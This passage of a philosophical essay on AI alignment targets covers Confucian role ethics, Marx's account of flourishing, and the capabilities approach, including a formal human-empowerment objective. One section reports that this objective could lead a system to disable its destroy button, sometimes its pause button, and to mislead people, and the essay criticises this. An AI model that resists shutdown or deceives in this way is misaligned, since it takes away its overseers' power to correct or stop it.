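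Others doubt that roles can be kept in check without outside principles. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Higgins's worry that strong demands to conform will oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who performs a role atypically. Bell has accepted that more fundamental moral principles must constrain roles. This is a large concession, because a designer who took a system's duties entirely from existing roles could not tell which roles to leave out.

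Confucians value deference, but they also recognise a duty to remonstrate with someone who is going wrong. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should likewise object when a user proposes to break a shared norm, with a rebuke if necessary, even if that is impolite.

### From the classics to machines

Most work on value alignment looks for values that everyone can agree on, according to the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong. In *Value Alignment* (2024), a conference abstract, Wong suggests two alternatives to consensus: agonism, which is Chantal Mouffe's view that politics should keep conflict alive, and Confucian harmony. In *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, Xie proposes something similar, called "harmony in diversity", arguing that people disagree too deeply for any universal standard. A designer who followed Wong could judge a model by whether people with different values can go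 on living with it and correcting it, rather than by whether it matches an agreed list. Wong had earlier described good technological development as a continuous adjustment between people, society and technology. But he gives no procedure in the abstract, and without one it is hard to tell whether people are in harmony or a minority has given up.

Role-based proposals are more concrete. *Analects* 2.12 declares that the exemplary person is not a vessel, meaning not a mere tool, and many scholars conclude that a Confucian machine is a contradiction in terms. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, replies that developers can still train a system for particular relationships instead of having it treat every user as an anonymous stranger. Williams and colleagues sketch how to write this down. They replace the five classical relationships with five for robots: owner and owned, supervisor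 and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. A norm then has the form

R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R states who holds which role, C describes the circumstances, and A is the action that suits them. For the tutor, R could be "X teaches Y", C "Y has not yet tried question 4", and A "X offers Y a hint". Each part also carries a lower and an upper probability, because a robot may be wrong about whom it is dealing with.

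The formula contains no preferences, but they can still enter through the designers' decisions about which actions are benevolent in each role. Williams and colleagues allow designers to use a utilitarian calculation for this. One of the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's three Confucian rules for robots also concerns preferences. A robot should fulfil its role, help people to improve morally, and avoid imposing on anyone what they least prefer.

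Roles can also conflict. Zhu imagines a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine, and concludes that the roles of doctor and patient don't settle whether her health or her refusal comes first. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves open how a system would learn such duties for itself.

Williams and colleagues describe an experiment comparing a robot's role-based refusals, such as "a good instructor wouldn't do that", with refusals that simply called cheating wrong. Preliminary results suggested that the role-based refusals made the robot seem better at its role but might do less to make people mindful of what they were doing.

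Bell offers a simpler test in his essay *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (April 2026). He asks how a machine affects the time and affection people give one another. Confucians will welcome self-driving cars because passengers can talk with the people they love. They will also welcome care robots that leave an old person more time with her family. But they will worry if she becomes attached to the machine, so Bell suggests making the robot ugly instead of cute. AI teachers are a second choice for places without human teachers, because a good teacher earns trust, sets an example, and eats, drinks and sings with students after class.

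A designer can use this test without knowing any Chinese philosophy, by checking whether families visit more or less often once the robot arrives. But Bell gives no evidence that ugliness prevents attachment, and Zhu mentions stories of soldiers risking their lives to save military robots. The test also works poorly for a widow whom nobody visits, because an ugly robot would deprive her of some comfort without leading any relatives to visit.

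### Can a duty be a preference?

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that training on preferences can't represent relational ethics, "because relational obligations are not preferences". They say a preference is what a user would choose if asked, while a relational obligation arises from a system's design, often without anyone choosing it. Their framework is posthumanist and concerns bonds between people and machines, but if the argument is sound, it should also apply to Confucian duties.

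A utility function can represent most role duties. It can rank any outcomes we can describe, including "the teacher gave a hint" and "the son kept quiet about the sheep", so a developer can give the dutiful outcome a higher number. This fails only if the duty is absolute, meaning that no gain could justify even a tiny risk of breaking it. Such a ranking violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and no single number per outcome can represent it. But few role duties are absolute. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor with a student in urgent need and a report due to a funder on the same day. The supervisor has to weigh one duty against the other.

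Pasandi and Pasandi make a stronger point when they say that comparing single answers misses effects that build up over months, such as dependence on a companion chatbot. But this is a limit of the data, because a developer could ask people after six months how they feel about the whole relationship, and their answers would still be preferences.

The objection is much more convincing about where duties come from. Suppose a daughter doesn't want to visit her father in hospital, and he doesn't mind whether she comes. A Confucian would say she should go, even though neither of them prefers it. A preferentist can reply that she would want to go if she were wiser. That may be true, but "wiser" here means something like "a better daughter", so the standard still comes from her role.

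Which roles bind people still depends partly on what they want. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, whom *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites, holds that people don't freely choose their role obligations, but that those obligations depend to some extent on acceptance. A daughter didn't choose her father, but if he had beaten her for years, her refusal to continue in the role would weigh heavily in deciding whether it still bound her.

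A developer can write the duties of a role, such as a tutor's, into an AI system's objective, but collecting users' preferences isn't enough to discover those duties. Pupils' ratings can help show whether a tutor's hints worked, but a one-star rating from a pupil who gave it because she wanted the answer doesn't show that the tutor taught her badly.

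## What did Marx mean by human development?

Karl Marx (1818–83) judged a life by what people get to do with their abilities, whereas Confucians judge it largely by its relationships. He thought most people of his time got to do very little with their abilities. His richest account of this is in notebooks he wrote in Paris between April and August 1844, first published in 1932.

### Powers that people direct themselves

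In *Karl Marx and the Capabilities Approach*, the political theorist David Leopold explains that Marx used "essential human powers" to mean the central human capacities and a drive to develop and use them. People flourish when they have sufficiently developed and used these powers.

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx compares human work with that of bees, beavers and ants. Animals make only what they or their young immediately need, while people also make things when they have no immediate need, and care whether the result is beautiful. Marx calls "free, conscious activity" the character of the human species, so development has to be self-directed. A tutoring program that drilled a pupil to a high standard in subjects she never chose would develop her abilities without letting her direct that development.

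Marx never listed what people need, but Leopold collects fourteen requirements from Marx's scattered remarks. Six are basic: food, warmth and shelter, light and air, movement, hygiene, and sex. Another six are recreation, culture, education, artistic expression, love, and aesthetic pleasure. The remaining two are fulfilling work and meaningful community, and Marx's complaint against capitalism depends heavily on them.

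### Four separations

Alienation is the separation of things that belong together, and Marx found four such separations in wage labour. Suppose a woman rates chatbot answers at home for a few cents each. She is separated from her product, because her ratings train a model she doesn't own, and the better she does her job, the stronger she makes a company in which she has no say. She is also separated from her own activity, because she has to follow a guideline on what counts as a good answer and does the work only for the money. Marx called such labour forced, even when the worker has signed a contract.

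People can do creative work for its own sake, but the rater uses that ability only to stay alive, which separates her from human nature as Marx understood it. She is also separated from other people, because she competes with other raters for tasks, and she and the company treat each other as a means.

Leopold points out that Marx described alienation mainly in terms of these objective separations, which do not depend on the rater's mood, and treated feelings as secondary. In *The Holy Family*, Marx wrote that property owners suffer the same self-estrangement as workers but feel at ease in it. He thought religion similarly gave people an illusory happiness that made a bad situation bearable. A rater who likes her job may therefore still be alienated, even if she reports being satisfied with it.

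Another reason Marx distrusted wants is that sellers can create them. He wrote in the same manuscripts that under private property everyone speculates on creating a new need in someone else, to make that person dependent. A company that runs a video feed can raise its satisfaction scores by showing viewers what they already like, but it can also do so by training them to like videos that are cheap to provide.

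Marx looked to needs, by which he meant much more than survival. His examples include buying books, going to the theatre and going dancing. A critic can, however, call anyone alienated and dismiss her protests as a symptom. That danger is smaller if the critic sticks to the four separations, because an outsider can check whether the rater has a say in her work or could afford to leave it. The outsider would find it much harder to check whether her wish for a new phone is genuine.

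### Each and all

In *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels describe the society they want as one where "the free development of each is the condition for the free development of all". This makes each person's free development a condition for everyone's, though the sentence is easy to misremember the other way round.

Suppose we could score ten people's development. One policy gives everybody a 6, for a total of 60. Another gives nine people an 8 and the tenth person 0, for a total of 72. An equally weighted sum like Harsanyi's ranks the second policy higher. The Manifesto's formula rules it out, because the tenth person's development is a condition of everyone else's and nobody may trade it away. Leopold accordingly counts Marx among the ethical individualists. Marx complained that capitalism became more productive while confining each worker to a narrow task that developed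 only a fragment of her abilities, and in his view the rise in humanity's total powers did not make up for that.

The formula can't rank policies that all leave somebody out, and those are often the only ones available. It also describes a society in which classes have already disappeared. Earlier in the same chapter, Marx and Engels call for "despotic inroads" on property and want the middle-class owner "swept out of the way". They mean that nobody should be able to use property to control other people's labour, but the formula doesn't limit what a government may do to owners before classes disappear. A planning system that aimed for this society would need separate rules about how to get there.

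### Marx and the capabilities approach

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, the main theorists of the capabilities approach, both name Marx as a forerunner. Leopold finds that they share Marx's interest in what people can do with their resources. In his 1875 notes on a socialist programme, Marx expected workers to receive pay in proportion to their labour just after a revolution, but he thought this principle flawed. He argued that two workers who do the same work for the same pay are not equally well off if only one has children to feed. Leopold adds that Marx, Sen and Nussbaum all value choice, treat each person as an end, and refuse to reduce all goods to a single scale.

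Marx's idea of human development is more demanding than Nussbaum's. Her requirements for work could exclude child labour and sexual harassment but still allow dull jobs, while Marx wanted work to be creative. He also wanted a community of rough equals who act partly out of concern for one another. Leopold suspects that Nussbaum's version of community could coexist with large inequalities and enlightened self-interest.

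### Do people flourish through others or through themselves?

In *Flourishing Together*, Jan Kandiyali (2026) interprets Marx's ideal as one in which people realise themselves by using and developing their powers in ways that give others what they need to flourish. In an earlier article, *The Importance of Others*, he bases this reading on Marx's 1844 notes on the economist James Mill and sets five conditions for fully unalienated work. It must be work that develops the worker's powers, that meets another person's need, that she does partly to meet that need, that the other person uses and appreciates, and that she does freely.

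A doctor who loves medicine and wants her patients to recover can meet all five, but an equally skilled doctor who cares only about money and reputation can't. Washing dishes is drudgery, but it need not be alienated if someone does it willingly for a grateful family. Kandiyali's *What Makes Communism Possible?* describes a carpenter who enjoys making tables and then learns that, because of a shipping company's mix-up, people are burning them as firewood. Her work would probably now seem pointless to her, even though she enjoyed every hour of it.

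Jon Elster defended a more individual reading, on which self-realisation is the full and free use of a person's own abilities. *The German Ideology* supports this reading, since Marx and Engels imagine people there hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon and criticising after dinner, as they please. Elster noted that nobody may then want to mend the sewers. G. A. Cohen thought that Marx relied on limitless abundance to avoid this problem, and that the planet can't supply it.

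Kandiyali replies that people who want to be useful will consider other people's needs when they choose their work. Someone who would most enjoy architecture might become a doctor in a town with too many architects. Everyone could share the remaining drudgery. This would require far less than limitless abundance, but Kandiyali acknowledges that it depends on a prediction about human motives. He leaves open how willing producers would find out what distant strangers need, a problem that markets solve with prices.

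The notes on Mill support Kandiyali's reading and the hunting passage supports Elster's, so Marx may have held both views without reconciling them. Neither view makes the group matter more than its members. In his doctoral thesis, *Karl Marx's Individualistic Conception of the Good Life* (2014), Kandiyali had already argued that Marx was uncompromisingly committed to ethical individualism.

### The tennis player and the utopian

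Marx's view is perfectionist, since it values the use of certain human powers apart from any pleasure they bring. The liberal philosopher Will Kymlicka objects that some people have other priorities. For example, one person might prefer to earn the money for her tennis through two hours of alienated labour rather than four hours of unalienated labour. He asks why society should favour people who care more about their work.

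Kandiyali replies that Kymlicka defines alienated labour too loosely by including work that is merely dull. He adds that unalienated production includes unpaid activities such as raising a child, and he expects people to choose unalienated work without coercion. These replies reduce the number of people with a complaint, but they don't help someone who understands the options and still wants more tennis. A system that measured only her development would record her choice as a failure. Marx's insistence on self-direction is a good reason to let her choose tennis.

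Others find the whole vision utopian. Leopold thinks that fulfilling work and real community are demanding but not obviously impossible, and that Marx's society would still have unrequited lovers, moral disagreements and serious illness. Nussbaum warns against standards that no nation could meet under current conditions. Leopold replies that this objection, applied strictly, would also rule out full equality between the sexes as a goal, since no country has yet achieved it.

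### Who owns the tutor?

In the manuscripts, Marx asks who owns the product of labour if the worker doesn't, and answers that another person must. The same question applies to AI. Imagine two tutoring programs that give identical hints. A company trained one on teachers' lesson plans and sold it to schools, which then dismissed the teachers. Teachers jointly control the other and use it to mark spelling tests while they teach. A developer who compared only the programs' answers would call them equally well aligned, but Marx would not.

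Marx saw the same issue with factory machines. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether inventions had lightened anyone's toil. In a passage of *Capital* that Kandiyali quotes, Marx replied that lightening toil was never the purpose of machines under capitalism. He said owners used them to make goods cheaper and to lengthen the part of the day in which the worker produced for them without pay. By the same reasoning, an AI system that halves the time a task takes could give workers a free afternoon or twice as many tasks, depending on who decides how the saved time is used.

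Bell applies a communist test to AI as well as a Confucian one, which concerns time with loved ones. In the communist ideal, machines do the necessary labour and people do creative work. Communists will therefore welcome a self-driving car if its passengers write or paint, and a robot caregiver if it helps someone cook magnificent meals. They will welcome AI that helps composers improve their music, as long as it does not displace or discourage human creativity. Bell adds that driving can also be creative, as it is for racing drivers.

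Kandiyali's reading makes the care robot harder to judge. He points out that if manna from heaven met everyone's needs, many people would lose the fulfilment of providing for others. A son who hands his mother's care to a robot gains time to paint, but he may also lose some of the most worthwhile work he had. If Kandiyali is right, "automate whatever is necessary" is a poor summary of Marx. It doesn't follow that the son should have to care for his mother himself, since forced care would be alienated too.

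O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reach similar conclusions from post-growth economics, which criticises the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve human well-being if companies develop it in an economy that doesn't serve it. They compared job satisfaction and meaning with exposure to automation across 417 occupations. Using 2013 estimates of exposure, they found that the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. With 2023 estimates, which account for language models, that pattern weakened or even reversed, and the exposed occupations included teachers and therapists.

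Exposure doesn't mean employers will replace these workers, and the satisfaction figures come from surveys, which a Marxist would treat with caution. Still, the change weakens the hope that machines will take the dull jobs first. O'Neill and colleagues want governments to decide which tasks AI may do, so that people still have work such as teaching, care, research and the arts. They prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without purpose. They would also turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or move development to an international body like the physics laboratory CERN.

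A change of owner wouldn't be enough. A cooperative could run an addictive video feed, and a ministry can be as remote from its workers as a corporation. In Marx's account of alienation, the people who do the work must control it, which is a stronger demand than public ownership.

### Whose ideas become the target?

According to the Manifesto, the ruling ideas of each age have always been those of its ruling class, and the law is that class's will made binding on everyone. A Marxist can extend this to the companies that choose raters, write rubrics and publish constitutions for their models. A company's interests can affect the alignment target without anyone lying. If a firm earns its money from subscriptions, its staff may come to believe that a good tutor is one that pupils keep coming back to. Collecting users' preferences doesn't remove the problem because, as O'Neill and colleagues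 note, advertising heavily influences what people want.

This is a good reason to look closely at who wrote a target, but it doesn't show that the target is wrong. A rule against deceiving users may suit a company and still be right. The suspicion also applies to Marxists in power. Marx and Engels claimed that communists understood the direction of history better than the mass of workers did, and a company that claimed to know its users' real needs would be making a similar claim.

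### What a programmer would still have to decide

Marx declined to write "recipes for the cook-shops of the future", meaning detailed plans for a future society. *For Karl Marx, Human Flourishing Is Inherently Social* (Jacobin, 2025) quotes Cohen's reply that without recipes we have no reason to expect food we like.

Anyone turning Marx's ideal into an AI objective would have to specify much that he left out. Marx gives no weights for the fourteen requirements, and Leopold finds no suggestion that more love could make up for less intellectual exercise. To combine the requirements into a single reward number, a programmer would have to invent exchange rates between them. She could instead set a minimum for each, much as O'Neill and colleagues propose meeting several thresholds at once without maximising anything. But Marx doesn't say how much education or fulfilling work is enough, or whose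 needs come first when there isn't enough for everyone.

Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, argues that Marx soon rejected the idea of a fixed human essence and came to see human nature as the sum of people's social relationships. Leopold thinks Marx's picture of flourishing changed little. If Kamenka is right, a list of needs from 1844 could go out of date as society changes, and an AI system that helped change society would also change the standard for judging the system.

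## What does the capabilities approach measure, and can a machine pursue it?

Marx specified no weights or minimum levels that a programmer could use. The capabilities approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, fills part of that gap. But whereas Marx wanted people to develop and use their powers, Sen and Nussbaum focus on what people are really free to do, whether or not they do it. That appeals to anyone who wants an AI system to improve people's lives without telling them how to live.

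### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) repeats a standard example that compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither is eating enough, so their functionings are alike, but only the person who is fasting is free to eat. A count of calories would miss this difference, and a satisfaction survey might too if the starving person had learned to expect little.

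Owning something useful doesn't guarantee a capability. Whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning depends on conversion factors, which may be personal (skills, health), social (norms, institutions) or environmental (climate, geography). Ratti and Graves give the example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands but adds very little in a desert. Similarly, a pupil with free access to a tutoring program may learn nothing because she can't yet read the hints, her family expects her to look after her brothers after school, or storms cut off the power.

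A developer who counts pupils' accounts is measuring resources, and one who looks at their test scores is measuring functionings. To measure capability, the developer would have to know what pupils could do if they chose to, but their behaviour shows only what they chose. The technology may also change the capability the developer is trying to measure. Ratti and Graves point out that social media have changed what people take a personal relationship to be, and so what "affiliation" means as a capability.

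### Ten capabilities or an open list

Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter. In 2004 he argued against a single list drawn up by theorists, because he thought the choice should depend on its purpose and on public discussion. Nussbaum did write a list, starting from what human dignity requires. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that a government should bring every citizen up to a threshold on each. Ratti and Graves find it unclear where the thresholds lie. They interpret the list as open to additions, but hold that a society can't remove an item without violating dignity.

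If everyone can reach all ten thresholds, a programmer doesn't have to set the exchange rates that Marx's requirements seemed to need. But when money or time is short, the list doesn't settle whether to treat one person's illness or teach another to read. Sen's version adapts better to different places, but a programmer can't code it until people have held the discussion it requires.

### When does a system benefit someone?

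London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a formal test. They represent what a person does and is as a bundle of functionings, b, which depends on four things:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is her resources, s the relevant conditions of her society, c her own characteristics, and f the way she uses what she has. At any moment she can change x and f but not s or c. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles she could reach. Her real freedom, Q*, is the set of bundles in Q that also meet a minimum on every fundamental capability. For the fundamental capabilities, London and Heidari point to Nussbaum's ten.

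London and Heidari then rate each bundle by the person's own considered values. They use several ratings because a single scale would imply that any part of a life can be traded for any other. For example, a medical student might judge lives by career and family. Being a surgeon scores 8 for career and 3 for family, being a family doctor scores 5 and 7, and being a hospital manager scores 4 and 5. The manager's life is worse than the family doctor's on both counts, so it is ruled out. The other two are her maximal life plans, and London and Heidari leave the choice between them to her.

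An AI system may affect her only if it meets two conditions. If she could reach a life above all the minimums before the system acted, she must still be able to reach one afterwards. And for each of her maximal plans, she must still have an option at least as good on every rating. A system that closed off a career in surgery would break the second condition, even though the family doctor's ratings add up to more than the surgeon's.

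London and Heidari also separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. For many people, a voice-controlled speaker that saves them picking up the phone is only a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's access to a fundamental capability or advances her life plans. Their example is an older person in early cognitive decline who is starting to struggle with shopping. A system that plans meals within her budget could help her stay independent, and if she loves to cook, it would also help her keep doing something that matters deeply to her.

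Taken literally, the condition about life plans would rule out a lot of ordinary progress. London and Heidari define an interaction as anything an AI system does that changes a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions. Suppose machine translation ends the career a translator valued most, and none of her remaining options is as good by her own standards. The condition would then forbid machine translation, no matter how many people can now read foreign books because of it.

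London and Heidari offer their test as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They do not intend anyone to automate it at present, and they expect ethical and technical problems for anyone who tries. The test covers only adults who are competent to decide for themselves, so it doesn't apply to the twelve-year-old with her worksheet.

### Counting goals instead of listing capabilities

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the list of fundamental capabilities with a measure that a machine can calculate. They say that such a list is hard to compile, and that a system using one would need a deep understanding of what the items mean. Their measure, which they say Sen's work inspired, needs only a world model and a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. The world model describes the possible states of the world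 and how actions lead from one to another. A goal is any set of states that a person might want to bring about, and the system never guesses which goals people actually have. Heitzig and Potham want to find out whether such a system could still be useful as well as safe.

The calculation begins with C, a person's capability to attain one particular goal. C is 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise, it is the average value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore her chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With a factor of 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.90. Her chance depends on her mistakes, other people's behaviour and social norms, so conversion factors enter the calculation.

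Heitzig and Potham justify each formula with axioms. They require, among other things, that C depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that the system be able to compute it one step at a time. Many formulas would satisfy these axioms, and they acknowledge choosing the simplest.

A person's power, I, combines her capabilities over all n possible goals:

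I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ), with ζ greater than 1

The axioms determine everything in the formula except ζ and the unit of measurement. Every goal counts equally, whatever its content. A better chance at any goal means more power, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives her more power. Together, these requirements mean that power must be calculated from a sum over goals. Heitzig and Potham also value reliability, so shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. The function applied to each C must therefore curve upwards. Delaying everything equally must not change which situation is better, and only a power of C meets both requirements. Finally, if a life consists of two unconnected parts, her power in the whole should be the sum of her power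 in each, which requires taking the logarithm of the sum over goals.

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8, or 3 bits of power. Power also depends heavily on reliability. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each outcome has a C of ½. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

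The formula also gives different values for fasting and starving. If the only goals are "has eaten" and "has not eaten", a person who fasts can attain either and so has 1 bit, while a starving person can attain only one and has 0 bits.

### Two people and their goals

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

The definition of P starts from ethical individualism, so P must depend only on each person's power. A footnote mentions that the power of groups could be measured as well. P must not depend on who is who, and it must rise when anyone gains power. If someone has the same power in two situations, the amount must not affect how the situations compare. These axioms again force a sum. Under a further axiom, adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so the sum mostly reflects those who lack power. As before, an equal delay for everyone must not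 change the ranking.

The exact curve then follows from either of two more axioms. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score. Under the second, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The outer logarithm follows from a last axiom, about a single person whose life has unconnected parts.

The axioms allow any positive ξ, and a higher value protects the weakest more. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 in an earlier version of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and this value makes the arithmetic easy. Ana and Ben can each attain some number of goals with certainty.

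| Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Power in bits | Sum of 2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 10 and 1 | 0.501 | just under 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.375 | 1.42 |

If Ana goes from 8 goals to 4 and Ben goes from 2 to 4, P rises even though Ana loses more goals than Ben gains. From the same starting point, giving Ana 1,016 more goals raises P less than giving Ben two more. Once Ana has plenty of options, almost the only way to raise P is to help Ben.

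Unlike the utilities in Harsanyi's sum, C has a natural scale. Heitzig and Potham point out that it always lies between 0 and 1, so no one can count for more than others just because their scale is larger. But using C requires somebody to decide what counts as a goal.

The protection for the weakest has limits. Suppose everyone has two sure goals, and a policy would leave one person with only one, and so no choice. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for that loss, but gains to two others can. If Ben drops from two goals to one while two others rise from two to eight each, P rises from −0.58 to −0.32. Protecting one pupil's last choice against any gain to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The axioms don't determine ξ, so a programmer has to choose how strongly to protect people like Ben.

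A larger population also lowers the score. One person with eight goals scores 3, while a pair with eight goals each scores 2 together. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed group of people and expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

### Later years and uncertain outcomes

Long-term power, L, applies the same kind of formula to time and chance:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ·2^(−ηP₁) + γ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

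P₀ is the score now, P₁ the score one step later, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. The axioms are less decisive here. They allow formulas that reward, ignore or penalise swings in power over time. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalty, which makes η positive. They also make ρ positive so that the system has a reason to reduce uncertainty. With η and ρ at 1 and γ close to 1, two years at a P of 1 give a higher L than a year at 0 followed by a year at 2.

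The system then chooses actions by soft maximisation, which means that better actions are more likely but never certain:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(β·Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-term power that the system predicts after action a, again with a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the system can give either Ana her 1,016 extra goals or Ben his two, nothing happens afterwards, and η and ρ are 1. With β at 5, it helps Ben 81% of the time. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to choose the highest-scoring action every time, because the world model may be wrong and their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full maximisation could damage.

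### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from small models, including a limit on how many options the system would offer, because people choose less accurately from long menus. For one chooser with the noisy choice rule used in RLHF, the best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With b and ζ both at 2, that is about six. A tutor built this way might offer a pupil six exercises, whereas one that maximised the number of options would offer as many as it could.

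The system would also check some orders before carrying them out. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96, and a second check would lower it slightly. The system asks because she may have given the wrong command by mistake, whereas a machine in Russell's assistance game asks because it is uncertain about her preferences. The system would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better around a predictable machine.

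In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it expects people to pause it often, or if they depend on it heavily, it may disable both. This is a serious fault in a safety proposal, because people most need to destroy a machine when its model of the world is wrong, and the machine would use that same model to decide whether to let them. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might mislead people about one another when the truth would make cooperation harder.

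Heitzig and Potham have offered little experimental support so far. In the 2025 version they trained a robot in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't test how the formula weighs people against each other. Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper with methods for larger settings and empirical tests.

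Others have tested different measures of empowerment. In a study reported in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 18 people compared an assistant trained to increase their control over outcomes with a strong alternative. They preferred it 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is encouraging, though the study judged empowerment by asking people what they preferred. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in the simulations in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that raising one person's empowerment can greatly reduce another's.

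### The hitman and the wallpapers

Sen defined functionings as things a person may value doing or being, so the capabilities approach involves a judgement about which freedoms are worth having. Ratti and Graves argue that the capability to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing and conflicts with it. Heitzig and Potham's axiom that all goals count alike excludes this judgement. Under their measure, a man who can attain four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power, and learning to kill for money as a fifth raises his power to 2.32 bits.

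Heitzig and Potham have a partial defence. The system calculates everyone else's power by averaging over all the goals the man might have, including murder, so training him would reduce his possible victims' power. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to be particularly reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. It might well refuse to train the hitman, but only because his victims would lose more power than he gained. The defence fails when cruelty takes no options away from any human. Someone who learns to torment stray cats gains power, and the system subtracts nothing, because the formula covers only humans. Nussbaum's list at least includes living with other species.

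Trivial goals cause as much trouble as wicked ones. Suppose a woman can see a doctor and can also choose among 1,000 wallpapers for her phone. If these are 1,001 separate goals, losing the doctor lowers her measured power by 0.0014 bits. If each goal instead combines a wallpaper with seeing or not seeing the doctor, she has 2,000 goals, and losing the doctor lowers it by a full bit, about 700 times as much. But losing half the wallpapers would also lower it by exactly one bit. Under either count, she has about 10 bits left without a doctor, so the system would rank her as far more powerful than Ben with his four goals. Nussbaum would put her below the threshold for health and treat that as urgent.

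As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by what the system gradually learns about each person's actual aims. The wallpapers would then matter less. But the ability to become a hitman would count for more if a man badly wanted to be one, and the ability to see a doctor would count for less if a woman had given up hope of seeing one.

As a reading of Sen, the formula captures the difference between having a choice and having none, and it reflects what a person can really achieve with what she has. It leaves out the judgement about which choices matter, but whoever divides the world into goals has to make that judgement. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and that this can distort the measure. They describe an alternative that treats every state in the world model as a goal. The count then depends on how finely the model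 divides the world, so the modeller in effect writes a list of capabilities by choosing which differences to include. A model that distinguishes wallpapers but leaves out blood pressure would produce a poor list.

Language models may end up writing these world models, because nobody can build one by hand for every new situation. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, including Heitzig, tested five language models on this task in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 world models ran without formal errors, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. In the games, though, the language models mostly added structure, in one case bids that the instructions had ruled out. In open-ended situations, most of them left things out.

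Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how much this changes anyone's calculated power, but one of their cases suggests the effect could be large. In that case, a robot in Riyadh is arranging seats for a company dinner. The client wants men and women at the same tables, but a staff member tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. From this description, Qwen 3.8 produced a world model with five possible endings, while GPT-5.6 Sol's had two. If a guest could bring about any of the endings with certainty, and each counted as one goal, her power would be 2.3 bits in Qwen's model and 1 bit in GPT's.

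## Whose consent does each target need?

The guests at the dinner in Riyadh had no say in which world model the robot used, and few people have any say in what the AI systems around them aim at. Even a good target can lack authority, just as a stranger with excellent advice has no right to run someone else's household. So somebody has to agree to the target itself. This is separate from whether a system may turn down a particular request, since a person can resent a refusal and still accept the target behind it, or the reverse.

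### Three kinds of consent

A person gives actual consent when she says or does something, knowing what it means, in order to give permission. Signing a form before an operation is the usual example.

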